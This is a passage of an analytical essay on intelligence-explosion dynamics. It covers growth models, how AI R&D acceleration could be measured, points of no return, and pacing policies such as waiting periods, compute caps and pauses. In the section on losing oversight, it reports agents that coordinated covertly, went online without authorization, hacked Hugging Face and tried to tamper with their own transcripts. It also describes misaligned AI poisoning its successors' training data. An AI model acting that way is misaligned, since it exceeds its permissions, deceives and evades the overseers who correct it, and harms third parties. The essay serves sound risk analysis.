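Well-informed people draw very different conclusions from the same evidence. Häggström quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, as putting the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a debate in which Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

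### How the same start could fizzle

A slow start would lead inevitably to an explosion only if the loop stayed above the threshold through every future doubling, and none of these mechanisms guarantees that. For example, AI could stop taking over tasks while people still do a tenth of the work, or the difficulty of finding new ideas could start rising faster. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives only about a 60 percent chance that progress keeps accelerating after the initial boost from automated research.

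Early data may not show whether progress will accelerate. The table gives algorithmic efficiency in three versions of Jones's model with fully automated research and fixed compute. In all three, the first doubling takes a year.

| Months | Accelerating (λ − β = 0.2) | Steady (λ − β = 0) | Slowing (λ − β = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.43 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
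| 36 | 11.7 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| 48 | 38 | 16 | 10 |
| 72 | 1,800 | 64 | 24 |

After six months, the version heading for an explosion is slightly behind the others. After two years it is ahead of the slowing version by about a fifth, and after six years by a factor of 74. Modest early gains are therefore as compatible with a fizzle as with an explosion. Premise 4 is only that they are compatible with an explosion.

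A fizzle can also begin with a real speed-up. Suppose a new coding agent doubles a company's pace of algorithmic progress once, and AI's contribution then stops growing. The company uses up the easier ideas sooner, and its pace gradually falls back towards the old level. If β is 0.5 and efficiency had been growing sixfold a year, progress would be only about 1.26 times as fast as before by the end of the first year. Staying at double the old pace for several years, without faster growth in compute or staff, would be much stronger evidence of a growing feedback loop than reaching it briefly.

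### Measurements that would tell the cases apart

The most direct test is whether the percentage rate of progress rises or falls as algorithms improve, with compute and human staff held constant. Each doubling of efficiency raises the rate by 15 percent in the accelerating version above and lowers it by 13 percent in the slowing version. At the sixfold annual rate, efficiency doubles 2.6 times in a year, after which the rate of progress would be 43 percent higher in the accelerating version and 30 percent lower in the slowing one.

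That is a twofold difference, which careful measurement could detect. But METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's acceleration, from 1.5 to 2.8, is almost as wide. Compute and staff also keep growing, which can sustain the pace even if the AI loop is weakening. A company could correct for this growth by giving new and old models the same compute budget to do research and checking whether the newer ones find larger improvements.

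The share of work that people still do is also worth tracking, as long as companies record what that work is. A fall from 20 to 10 percent matters much more if AI has begun to choose research directions than if it has only taken over the last of the coding. Measuring the time between improved models would show whether the cycle is getting shorter.

Anthropic's capability scores are slight evidence that the pace is still rising. An earlier analysis in the documentation for one of its Haiku models put the acceleration at about 1.7, and the estimate rose to 1.9 once it included newer internal models, as Mowshowitz notes. An upward-bending curve would produce this pattern, but so could noise.

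Outsiders can run few of these tests because AI companies hold the data. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson and James Tillman, argues for publishing it. Outsiders also see only the released models, so they would learn of a change in the trend later than the companies would, and this delay matters more as the doublings get shorter.

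## How steep the growth could get and where it would end

Cotra's series fits infinitely many doublings of the pace into one year. Ord argues in his August 2026 paper that when equations predict infinite growth by a finite date, it is usually because they simplify feedback by treating it as continuous, whereas each step of a real feedback loop takes time.

### Why the standard equations reach infinity

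When *r* is above 1 in Jones's growth equation, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line that it never crosses, called a vertical asymptote. In this family of equations, even slightly super-exponential growth goes to infinity at a finite date, though that date may be decades away.

Ord shows that other equations behave differently. If f(A) is the speed of progress at capability level *A*, the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of the times needed for all the small gains along the way:

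t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

*A* can reach infinity by a finite date only if its doubling times add up to a finite total. Suppose *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A* × log *A*. Its doubling times then shrink roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, so *A* grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord thinks this could happen if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of AI researchers. But he considers the range of such cases narrow, because slightly steeper diminishing returns would end the super-exponential growth.

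### Growth in steps

The range becomes much wider once the model includes the time each cycle takes. Ord compares AI research to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the noise gets louder in steps of that length. Those steps are short enough to ignore, but in AI research they can last months.

If the generation time is fixed, capability can't reach infinity by any date, however large the gains. Only a finite number of cycles can finish before that date, and each adds a finite amount. Ord turns this into a theorem. Let T<sub>n</sub> be the time taken by the *n*th cycle and ΔA<sub>n</sub> the capability it adds. Capability reaches infinity in finite time if, and only if, both of these hold:

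- T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + T<sub>3</sub> + … adds up to a finite time
- ΔA<sub>1</sub> + ΔA<sub>2</sub> + ΔA<sub>3</sub> + … grows without limit.

Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the ancient puzzle about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. Huge gains can't make up for cycles that shrink too slowly. If the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n* months, a million cycles take only about 14 months, but the total time still grows without limit, so growth never reaches infinity in a finite time. If the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> months, infinitely many cycles fit into about 101 months, and even gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity. Nobody could tell these two patterns apart in data from a real company.

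### Solomonoff's example with a minimum step

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) imagined AI taking over the research that makes computing cheaper. In Ord's simplified version, AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. They run on those computers, so they think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling. The one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

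Yudkowsky posted a similar argument to a mailing list in 1996. Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown why computer power would keep doubling every two years of the AI's own thinking time. Both objections still apply to the simple version of the argument.

In Solomonoff's own model, the cost of computing halved every four years at first, and people had to keep spending money on more AI researchers. The model reached infinity after 4.6, 11.1 or 21.5 years, depending on how much they spent. Cutting spending a hundredfold made the wait less than five times as long, because computing kept getting cheaper. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations had broken down, but he thought it very likely that the scientific community, including its AI members, could grow at least a hundredfold in 11 years.

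Now suppose no cycle can take less than three months, about the length of a long training run. The table shows computing speed in Ord's version of the example, with and without this minimum. In the last column, the gains also grow once the cycles stop getting shorter, so successive cycles multiply speed by 4, 8, 16 and so on.

| Months | No minimum | Three-month minimum, each cycle doubles speed | Three-month minimum, growing gains |
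|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 48 | Infinite | 32 | 64 |
| 60 | – | 512 | 17 million |
| 72 | – | 8,192 | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

The three cases are identical for 45 months. With the minimum and constant gains, growth then settles into an exponential rate of 16-fold a year. With growing gains, it stays super-exponential, and speed is doubling about every two weeks by month 60, but it still doesn't become infinite in finite time.

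Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum generation time. An agent can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but such fast loops change only a small part of the system and would soon run out of improvements. With a minimum, growth is still rapid but doesn't reach infinity at a finite date, so he concludes that super-exponential growth without a singularity is the normal case. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

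Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a different model, in which each improvement takes a fixed time to make research better. If this feedback is 1.5 times as strong as the rising difficulty of research, a small extra gain can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year with six-month cycles. More staff and compute can bring growth closer to this limit, but only shorter cycles or stronger feedback can raise it.

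### More researchers or better ones

Solomonoff's example, like most recent models, describes an efficiency explosion, in which the same chips do more and more of the same kind of work. A literal intelligence explosion would produce AI that can think of things its predecessors could not. Chalmers calls the hardware version a "speed explosion" and points out that it could happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa. He adds that if each generation were twice as fast as the last and 10 percent more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within four years.

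Solomonoff argued that a machine with *n* times the capacity should be much more than *n* times as productive, because its parts can share ideas far more completely than separate people can. But AI might become enormously more efficient without becoming good at everything. Ord notes that unlimited compute might not help much with tasks whose answers a computer can't check.

A measure can go to infinity even when the change it describes is modest. Suppose an AI makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in 10,000, then none. The average number of tasks between mistakes goes from 100 to 10,000 to infinity, while the success rate rises only from 99 to 100 percent. Ord warns that METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR tests, but the AI might still learn new skills slowly or lack creativity.

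A large software explosion would probably bring both more AI researchers and better ones. Forethought cites a guess by Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute could let AI companies run 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. By that estimate, a company that began with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would end up with 30 million superhuman ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person.

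### Forethought's simulation

Forethought ran a simulation to estimate how much progress would happen in a year, starting when AI takes over all AI research. In the simulation, 30 equally capable AI copies replace each human researcher, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast, which increases labour 900-fold. Compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks. The result depends mainly on three numbers, which Forethought drew at random from wide ranges.

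| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress, compared with 2020–2024 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort (*r*), with fixed compute for experiments | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than 900 because researchers duplicate each other's work and share the same compute. A simple economic model gave a speed-up of 15 times. Five AI researchers in a survey guessed that overall AI progress would be about 5 times as fast, which Forethought converts to 10 times for software. Forethought chose a lower median partly because earlier AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

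For *r*, Forethought again adjusted Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, largely by guesswork, and this time arrived at a median of 1.2. A small change in any of the adjustments could put it below 1. In the simulation, *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits.

The simulation gives about a 60 percent chance that at least three years' worth of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of at least ten years' worth. For the same amounts of progress within four months, the chances are about 40 and 10 percent, respectively. Three years of overall progress here means six years of software progress, because Forethought assumes that software provided half of past progress and the simulation holds compute fixed.

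The feedback loop has little effect on these probabilities, which are close to what a constant speed-up would give. At the median values, each early doubling of software takes only about 3 percent less time than the last, and *r* falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limits. A sixfold initial speed-up that lasted a year would be enough for three years of progress, and about 60 percent of the assumed range for the speed-up is above six. Ten years of progress would require a 20-fold speed-up, and about 17 percent of the range is above that. In individual runs, though, a high *r* can make growth far steeper.

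Evidence from 2026 suggests that the low end of the range for the initial speed-up was too cautious, at least for one company. METR's figures imply that AI had already made Anthropic's algorithmic progress about 2.25 times as fast, although people still chose nearly all the research questions. But this also means that some of the speed-up, and some of the easy improvements, will be used up before full automation arrives. Forethought also ran a version in which AI's contribution grows gradually. The chance of making three years of progress in one year stayed at about 60 percent, while the chance of making ten years of progress in one year rose to about 30 percent, probably because this version assumed higher returns and more distant limits.

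Some other estimates are higher and some are lower. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks. Forecasters in a pilot study described by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) were more doubtful, giving an 18 percent chance that six years of progress would fit into two, even if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. That would be three years of progress per year, sustained for two years. However, the forecasters assumed less capable AI than Chan and colleagues did, because outperforming researchers on month-long projects falls short of full automation.

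### Where the limits lie

Software can't improve forever, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like a scientist. Forethought estimates how much room is left by comparing AI with the human brain, which needs roughly 10<sup>24</sup> operations to learn what an adult knows. If the first AI to automate AI research takes 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train, matching the brain's efficiency would be a 10,000-fold improvement. Brains are probably far from optimal, because people spend only part of their lives studying, much of what they study has little to do with their work, and brains are made of slow cells. Forethought guesses that better data and learning methods could improve efficiency by another factor of 10<sup>4</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup>.

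This is the least certain part of the simulation. The training compute needed to match GPT-2 fell about 700-fold in seven years, and nobody has seen software efficiency improve a millionfold, the lowest value in Forethought's range. The starting point may also be wrong. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. If that were enough for an automated researcher, the gap to human learning would be a hundredfold instead of 10,000-fold, and the ceiling would be closer by the same factor. Forethought also cites Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms.

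Hardware has its own limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives rough figures for all three feedback loops.

| Source of growth | Possible increase in effective compute | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10<sup>12</sup> | Efficiency of learning |
| Chip technology | 10<sup>6</sup> (about 200-fold with current methods) | Energy needed to erase a bit of information |
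| Chip production | 10<sup>5</sup> on Earth, 10<sup>14</sup> with all the Sun's energy | Energy supply |

Landauer's principle limits chip technology because erasing one bit of information always uses some energy. One joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures. If a simple calculation needs about ten erasures, a perfect chip could do 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per joule, compared with about 10<sup>13</sup> in 2025. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might exceed this limit.

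An explosion could stop well before any of these limits. Ord lists several earlier stopping points, including a lack of training data and the best performance neural networks can reach. He criticises the habit of assuming that an explosion ends only with a perfect reasoner. Two explosions could therefore end with AI at very different levels of ability.

### What the end of growth would look like

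As growth nears a limit, it usually follows an S-shaped curve. The standard example is the logistic equation,

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

where *K* is the ceiling. When *A* is 1 percent of *K*, it grows at 99 percent of its original percentage rate. At half of *K* the rate has halved, and at 90 percent only a tenth is left. Someone watching the early growth would therefore see almost no sign of the ceiling.

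Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. At first, human research drives exponential growth. Then AI shortens the generation time, so the growth rate itself rises and progress becomes super-exponential. Once generations can't get much shorter, growth continues as a much steeper exponential, and finally it levels off. *From AGI to ASI* also says that frictions should turn the growth into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity, but that nobody knows where they will begin to matter.

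In Burtsev's model, growth levels off as researchers use up the possibilities of one approach and feedback weakens. A new kind of AI architecture could then raise the ceiling and start another burst, and this could happen several times, with slower periods between bursts.

### Why a ceiling would not make it safe

In Burtsev's model, AI can also advance quickly even though its capability has a limit. Burtsev puts human-level AI halfway to that limit and superintelligence 80 percent of the way there. Getting from one to the other takes 72 years without feedback and about 12 years with feedback that barely passes the threshold. With strong feedback it takes less than half a year, even though the feedback is fading by the end. Burtsev chose these feedback strengths as illustrations because nobody has measured them.

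Progress doesn't have to accelerate for long to be dangerous. Ord considers a constant tenfold speed-up, which would bring a decade of ordinary AI progress every year. Solomonoff imagined how a century of science arriving in a single year would affect society, with relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all new at once. He wrote that people had decades to adjust to nuclear energy and still handled it badly.

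Fast progress would also widen the gaps between AI systems. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so a company six months behind the leader has about a third as much. If both progressed ten times as fast, a six-month lag would mean a 100,000-fold gap, and Ord worries that this would make it more likely that one company or country gains a decisive lead. Each new model would be a larger jump from the last, leaving less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Protective measures might not speed up as much as the threats. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

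Much of the change could come near the end. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models international limits on AI development, follows progress from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts in every scientific field. It assumes that this progress takes 18 months with no limits on development, and that research at the end is ten times as fast as at the start for the same amount of compute. The first half of the progress then takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Because the model assumes the total time and the speed-up, it can't predict when any of this would happen. It does show that growth can leave very little time to respond to what happens halfway, even if that growth stays finite and has a definite end point.

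## What a point of no return is, and whether the loop can still be stopped

Very fast growth would be much less dangerous if people could stop it whenever they chose. Premise 5 is that at some point they no longer can, and that point may pass before anyone notices.

### Losing influence before harm appears

Forecasters often date the arrival of powerful AI by its effect on economic growth. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that they should look instead for the moment when people lose the power to change the outcome. He thought this moment would probably come before world output began to grow faster, though it could come well after.

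One way to define a point of no return is by how much people can still lower the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose the best realistic efforts of governments, companies and researchers would cut that chance from 40 to 10 percent, which gives people 30 percentage points of influence. If the same efforts a year later could cut it only from 40 to 39 percent, the point of no return would have almost passed, even if nothing had gone wrong yet and the economy was growing at its usual rate.

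On this definition, people usually lose influence gradually, and the point of no return is the end of that decline. It comes at different times for different people. A legislature that doesn't know what a company is doing may lose its influence long before the company's managers do.

Regulators could keep AI out of hospitals and banks for years while it went on improving its successors inside a laboratory, so people could lose their influence without an economic boom to warn them. There could also be a boom without any loss of influence, if AI spread through the economy and stayed easy to control.

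### Four ways to lose control

People use "point of no return" for at least four different events, and some of these would be much easier to undo than others.

AI research may stop needing people, but that had probably not happened by late 2026. In September, METR (2026) found Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. If a later model can, its developer will still be able to switch off the chips, so full automation will be reversible on the day it happens. However, researchers can now stop a project they think is reckless by refusing to work on it, and after full automation only the people who control the hardware could stop it.

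People may also lose oversight of the research, even if they still do some of it. Chan and colleagues note that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee and describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, accessed the internet without authorization and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

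People found out and investigated, so this loss of oversight was temporary. A more gradual loss would be harder to reverse. People at Anthropic already supervise about a quarter of its research and development only at a high level. A company can hand such work back to people as long as it employs some who understand it, but if it stops training them, replacing their expertise could take years.

Chan and colleagues worry that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from those its developers intended, could "poison" the development of its successors. Suppose a model that selects training data slightly favours answers that look good over answers that are right. The next model would learn this tendency from the data and then select the data for the one after. If a new model were trained every three months, the flaw would have passed through four generations by the time people discovered it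 a year later.

The developer could go back to the last sound model and give up a year's work, provided it had kept that model and could tell which one it was. It would be stuck if it could only check for the flaw with AI systems that shared it. This kind of loss could become permanent while people were still able to shut the systems down, because they would see no reason to do so.

Finally, one company or state could get so far ahead that nobody else can check it. Chan and colleagues argue that today's checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. In late 2026, American AI companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

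A lead like that disappears if rivals catch up, but it may last if the leader uses those months to cripple its rivals' computer systems, or to automate the state functions whose staff would otherwise have to cooperate in a seizure of power. This is probably the hardest of the four to reverse, since someone would be defending it. It's also the only one in which some people stay in control, though nearly everyone else has passed the point of no return.

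### Is the loop inexorable?

As far as anyone could tell, none of these losses had become permanent by December 2026, and people were physically able to stop the loop. It runs on chips that need constant electricity, and it depends on companies deciding to spend money and start training runs. Even one argument against pausing implies that AI progress can be stopped. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) claims that a pause would probably bring on a long slump in AI research, because progress depends on investment momentum and markets are easily spooked.

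People who say the loop can't be stopped usually mean that companies have little incentive to stop, because each can stop only its own part of the loop. If five companies are about equally advanced and one of them stops, the other four carry on and the frontier moves almost as fast as before. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

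Late detection makes coordination harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Outsiders also depend on what the companies let them publish, as the redactions in METR's assessment show.

Institutions then need time to react. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. For each of three delays, the table shows how long the AI progress made during it would have taken at the old pace. One delay is the 113 days METR took to publish its review of Anthropic's July models, counted from the date the review assessed. The other two are illustrative.

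| Delay | Progress at twice the old pace | Progress at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days of safety tests | 4 months | 20 months |
| 113 days until an outside review appears | 7 months | 3 years |
| 18 months to pass a law and bring it into force | 3 years | 15 years |

If AI progress ran at ten times its old pace, then in the 18 months it took to pass a law, the field would make progress that would once have taken fifteen years. Fifteen years before late 2026, nobody had yet trained AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom.

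The table assumes a constant pace. Chan and colleagues calculate a tenfold acceleration within about a year and a half of full automation. In that calculation, algorithmic efficiency doubles nine times in 17 months, a gain of about 500-fold. At the starting pace, it would have doubled fewer than four times, a gain of about 14-fold. Legislators who drafted a law expecting the 14-fold gain would have to regulate systems after a 500-fold gain.

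This is a good argument against waiting, but it doesn't prove that institutions must be too slow. A legislature can pass a law in advance that lets an agency act within days when an indicator passes a set threshold. Chan and colleagues recommend this kind of preparation because they expect an explosion to outpace normal policymaking. The difficulty is choosing an indicator people will trust enough to act on.

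### The first warning threshold

Anthropic already has such an indicator. One of its early-warning thresholds is reached when AI doubles the company's pace of AI progress. METR thinks it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed this threshold, but it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Those two judgements are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But the episode shows how hard it is to act on a number that nobody can measure well. Plausible values run from 1.3 to 3, so a company that waits until its central estimate passes 2 could wait too long. A company that acts as soon as it can't rule out 2 should have acted by August, when Anthropic already called a doubling plausible in its private risk report.

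A doubling may also be a late signal, because in the simple model Cotra uses to convert uplift into acceleration, AI would have to multiply researchers' work about eightfold before overall progress doubled. A threshold of 1.5 times the earlier pace would require an uplift of only about 3.6 times, but it would be even easier to confuse with noise.

Outside review has had some effect. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR expected the company to revise the public version in line with its comments. But the review dates from May, and by July the question concerned newer models.

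Companies also set their own thresholds and can change them. Mowshowitz, discussing the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the laboratory will move the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects laboratories to act if a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. If he's right, the thresholds mostly prompt discussion. That has some value, but it doesn't reassure a rival company or a foreign government, which would need to know in advance what the laboratory will do when a model crosses one.

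### What Chan and colleagues want governments to do

Chan and colleagues propose three priorities for governments, the first of which is visibility. Companies use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them, and existing reporting laws either don't cover this use adequately or don't specify what to report. Governments could require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, how they decide to use a new model internally, and what incidents occur. They could also require companies to disclose how they divide spending among staff, compute for experiments, and compute for AI workers. The spending figures would help narrow the wide range of estimates for *r*, so the same law could improve forecasts as well as early warning.

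Chan and colleagues suggest going further for the leading companies, with independent tests before a company uses a new system internally, or auditors who work inside the company. The United States already does something like this with nuclear plants and banks. Permanent auditors would shorten the delays in the table above more than a faster written report could.

Their second priority is to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. The options include limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, isolated networks for automated research, and procedures with data-centre operators for pausing particular research workloads. The pause procedures matter most for a point of no return, because they mean that a named person knows how to stop the research. But Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except a favoured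 one, which would help create the unchecked lead that the powers are meant to prevent.

They also want countries to share information about incidents, develop ways to verify agreements, and make clear whether and how they would deter a rival from rapidly scaling up automated research. Otherwise, a government that sees a rival about to gain a decisive lead might threaten or take pre-emptive action.

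The third priority is adapting to an explosion that happens anyway, with emergency plans, better defences against engineered diseases, and legal limits on how governments use AI. Such safeguards can take years to establish. Chan and colleagues don't say how strictly any of this should apply, or at what level of automation, and they leave many of the trade-offs to policymakers. The signatories include Jack Clark of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so senior people at two competing companies could at least accept the list.

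### Why a six-week delay buys two or three days

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His November essay proposed laws with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators with employee-like access inside companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from building its successors without people, and wider measures to pace the frontier. He also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company said no incident had prompted the delay.

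The AI Futures Project estimated that the postponement would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay.

The figure is so small because Anthropic's staff and their AI agents keep finding better algorithms in November and December, and the model they start training in January benefits from all of them. The main loss is six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would have made research 6 percent faster, going six weeks without it loses 6 percent of 42 days, or about two and a half days of research. The AI Futures Project's model is much more detailed than this toy calculation, but its figure is small for the same reason.

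Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where companies are only a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since Anthropic may lose weeks of sales but only days of research to the delay. If so, the delay is weak evidence that a company will accept a real slowdown.

### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposed speed limit would have more effect. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The wait would lengthen the time between generations without changing the strength of the feedback. Amodei calls it "a control rod", which is slightly inaccurate because the rod in Fermi's pile weakened the chain reaction itself.

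*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. The table combines its results with Lifland's.

| Waiting period for every new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
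|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The delays grow from left to right because more progress happens during a fixed wait as the pace increases. At twice the old pace, a company that relies on a 60-day-old model is four months of ordinary progress behind where it could be. At ten times the old pace, it is 20 months behind.

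The delays are still much shorter than the sum of the waits, because researchers spend each wait working with the previous model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a case in which six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, but the simulated delay is 37. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After seeing the 14-day figure, he revised the lower speed to 85.

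All the figures in the table come from one model, which had badly underestimated the acceleration METR found, so there is little reason to trust the exact numbers. The ranking is more reliable because it follows from which part of the loop each measure slows down. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting periods would not add that much time.

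### What would buy more time

The simplest option is to wait longer before deploying a new model internally. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each version of a model with an auditor, and could use that version only for safety tests until the period ended. The post also mentions a much stricter idea from the AI Futures Project, to allow only AI trained at least nine months ago to help with AI research.

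annawang deliberately lets training continue during the wait. Blocking it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing, and would let algorithmic discoveries pile up until the next run used them all at once. Anthropic's postponed training run has this second weakness.

The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research, which would slow the research itself. Under Greenblatt's formula for research speed, halving the compute for experiments would make research about 27 percent slower, so a year under such a cap would delay progress by more than three months. The delay would be longer if the cap also covered the chips that run AI researchers. But inspectors would have to tell research apart from serving customers, which uses the same chips.

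Pachocki has proposed a different kind of limit. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain pretraining loss until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and wrote that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he sees several drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that such a limit would be good but weaker than the alternatives, partly because developers could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could surely still be extremely capable, but it would predict ordinary text badly, so its high loss would make it seem less capable than it was. The limit would also miss improvements made after pretraining.

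A complete halt to research by every leading developer would gain one day for each day it lasted. Lifland wants a halt as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is far shorter than that. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want development to resume, but as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but Lifland reads him as believing that a domestic slowdown might be enough.

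The disagreement stems mostly from different estimates of how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. If it takes a year, the United States could use its lead over China to proceed carefully and perhaps still finish first. If it takes ten years, no domestic measure, however strict, can work by itself.

A halt gains more if it comes late, provided people use the time for safety work, because at ten times the old pace, a one-month halt holds back ten months' worth of ordinary progress. But people are also most likely to miss the chance for a late halt. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) likewise argues that if the leading company fails to solve alignment during an explosion, avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause or aggressive pacing within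 that period.

Jurkovic thinks the best chances lie in persuading the companies themselves or the state of California. He would turn to the federal government only after an incident about ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Amodei would leave the California route open. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his essay as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

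### Could a pause be irreversible?

wolajacy fears a point of no return on the other side. If a pause broke the investment boom, people might never restart it, and wolajacy considers a future without superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. The researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear hard to understand. She compares it to a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put the flames out, in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it.

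The history of AI funding supports Grace's view. Funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and both times researchers eventually returned to AI with better computers. A pause could still lose investors a lot of money and seriously harm patients who might have benefited from faster medical research. But the chips, published methods and trained models would mostly survive, so a later generation could choose to resume development, whereas people who had lost control of a superintelligent AI could not choose to take it back.

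## Why alignment research may lag behind capabilities

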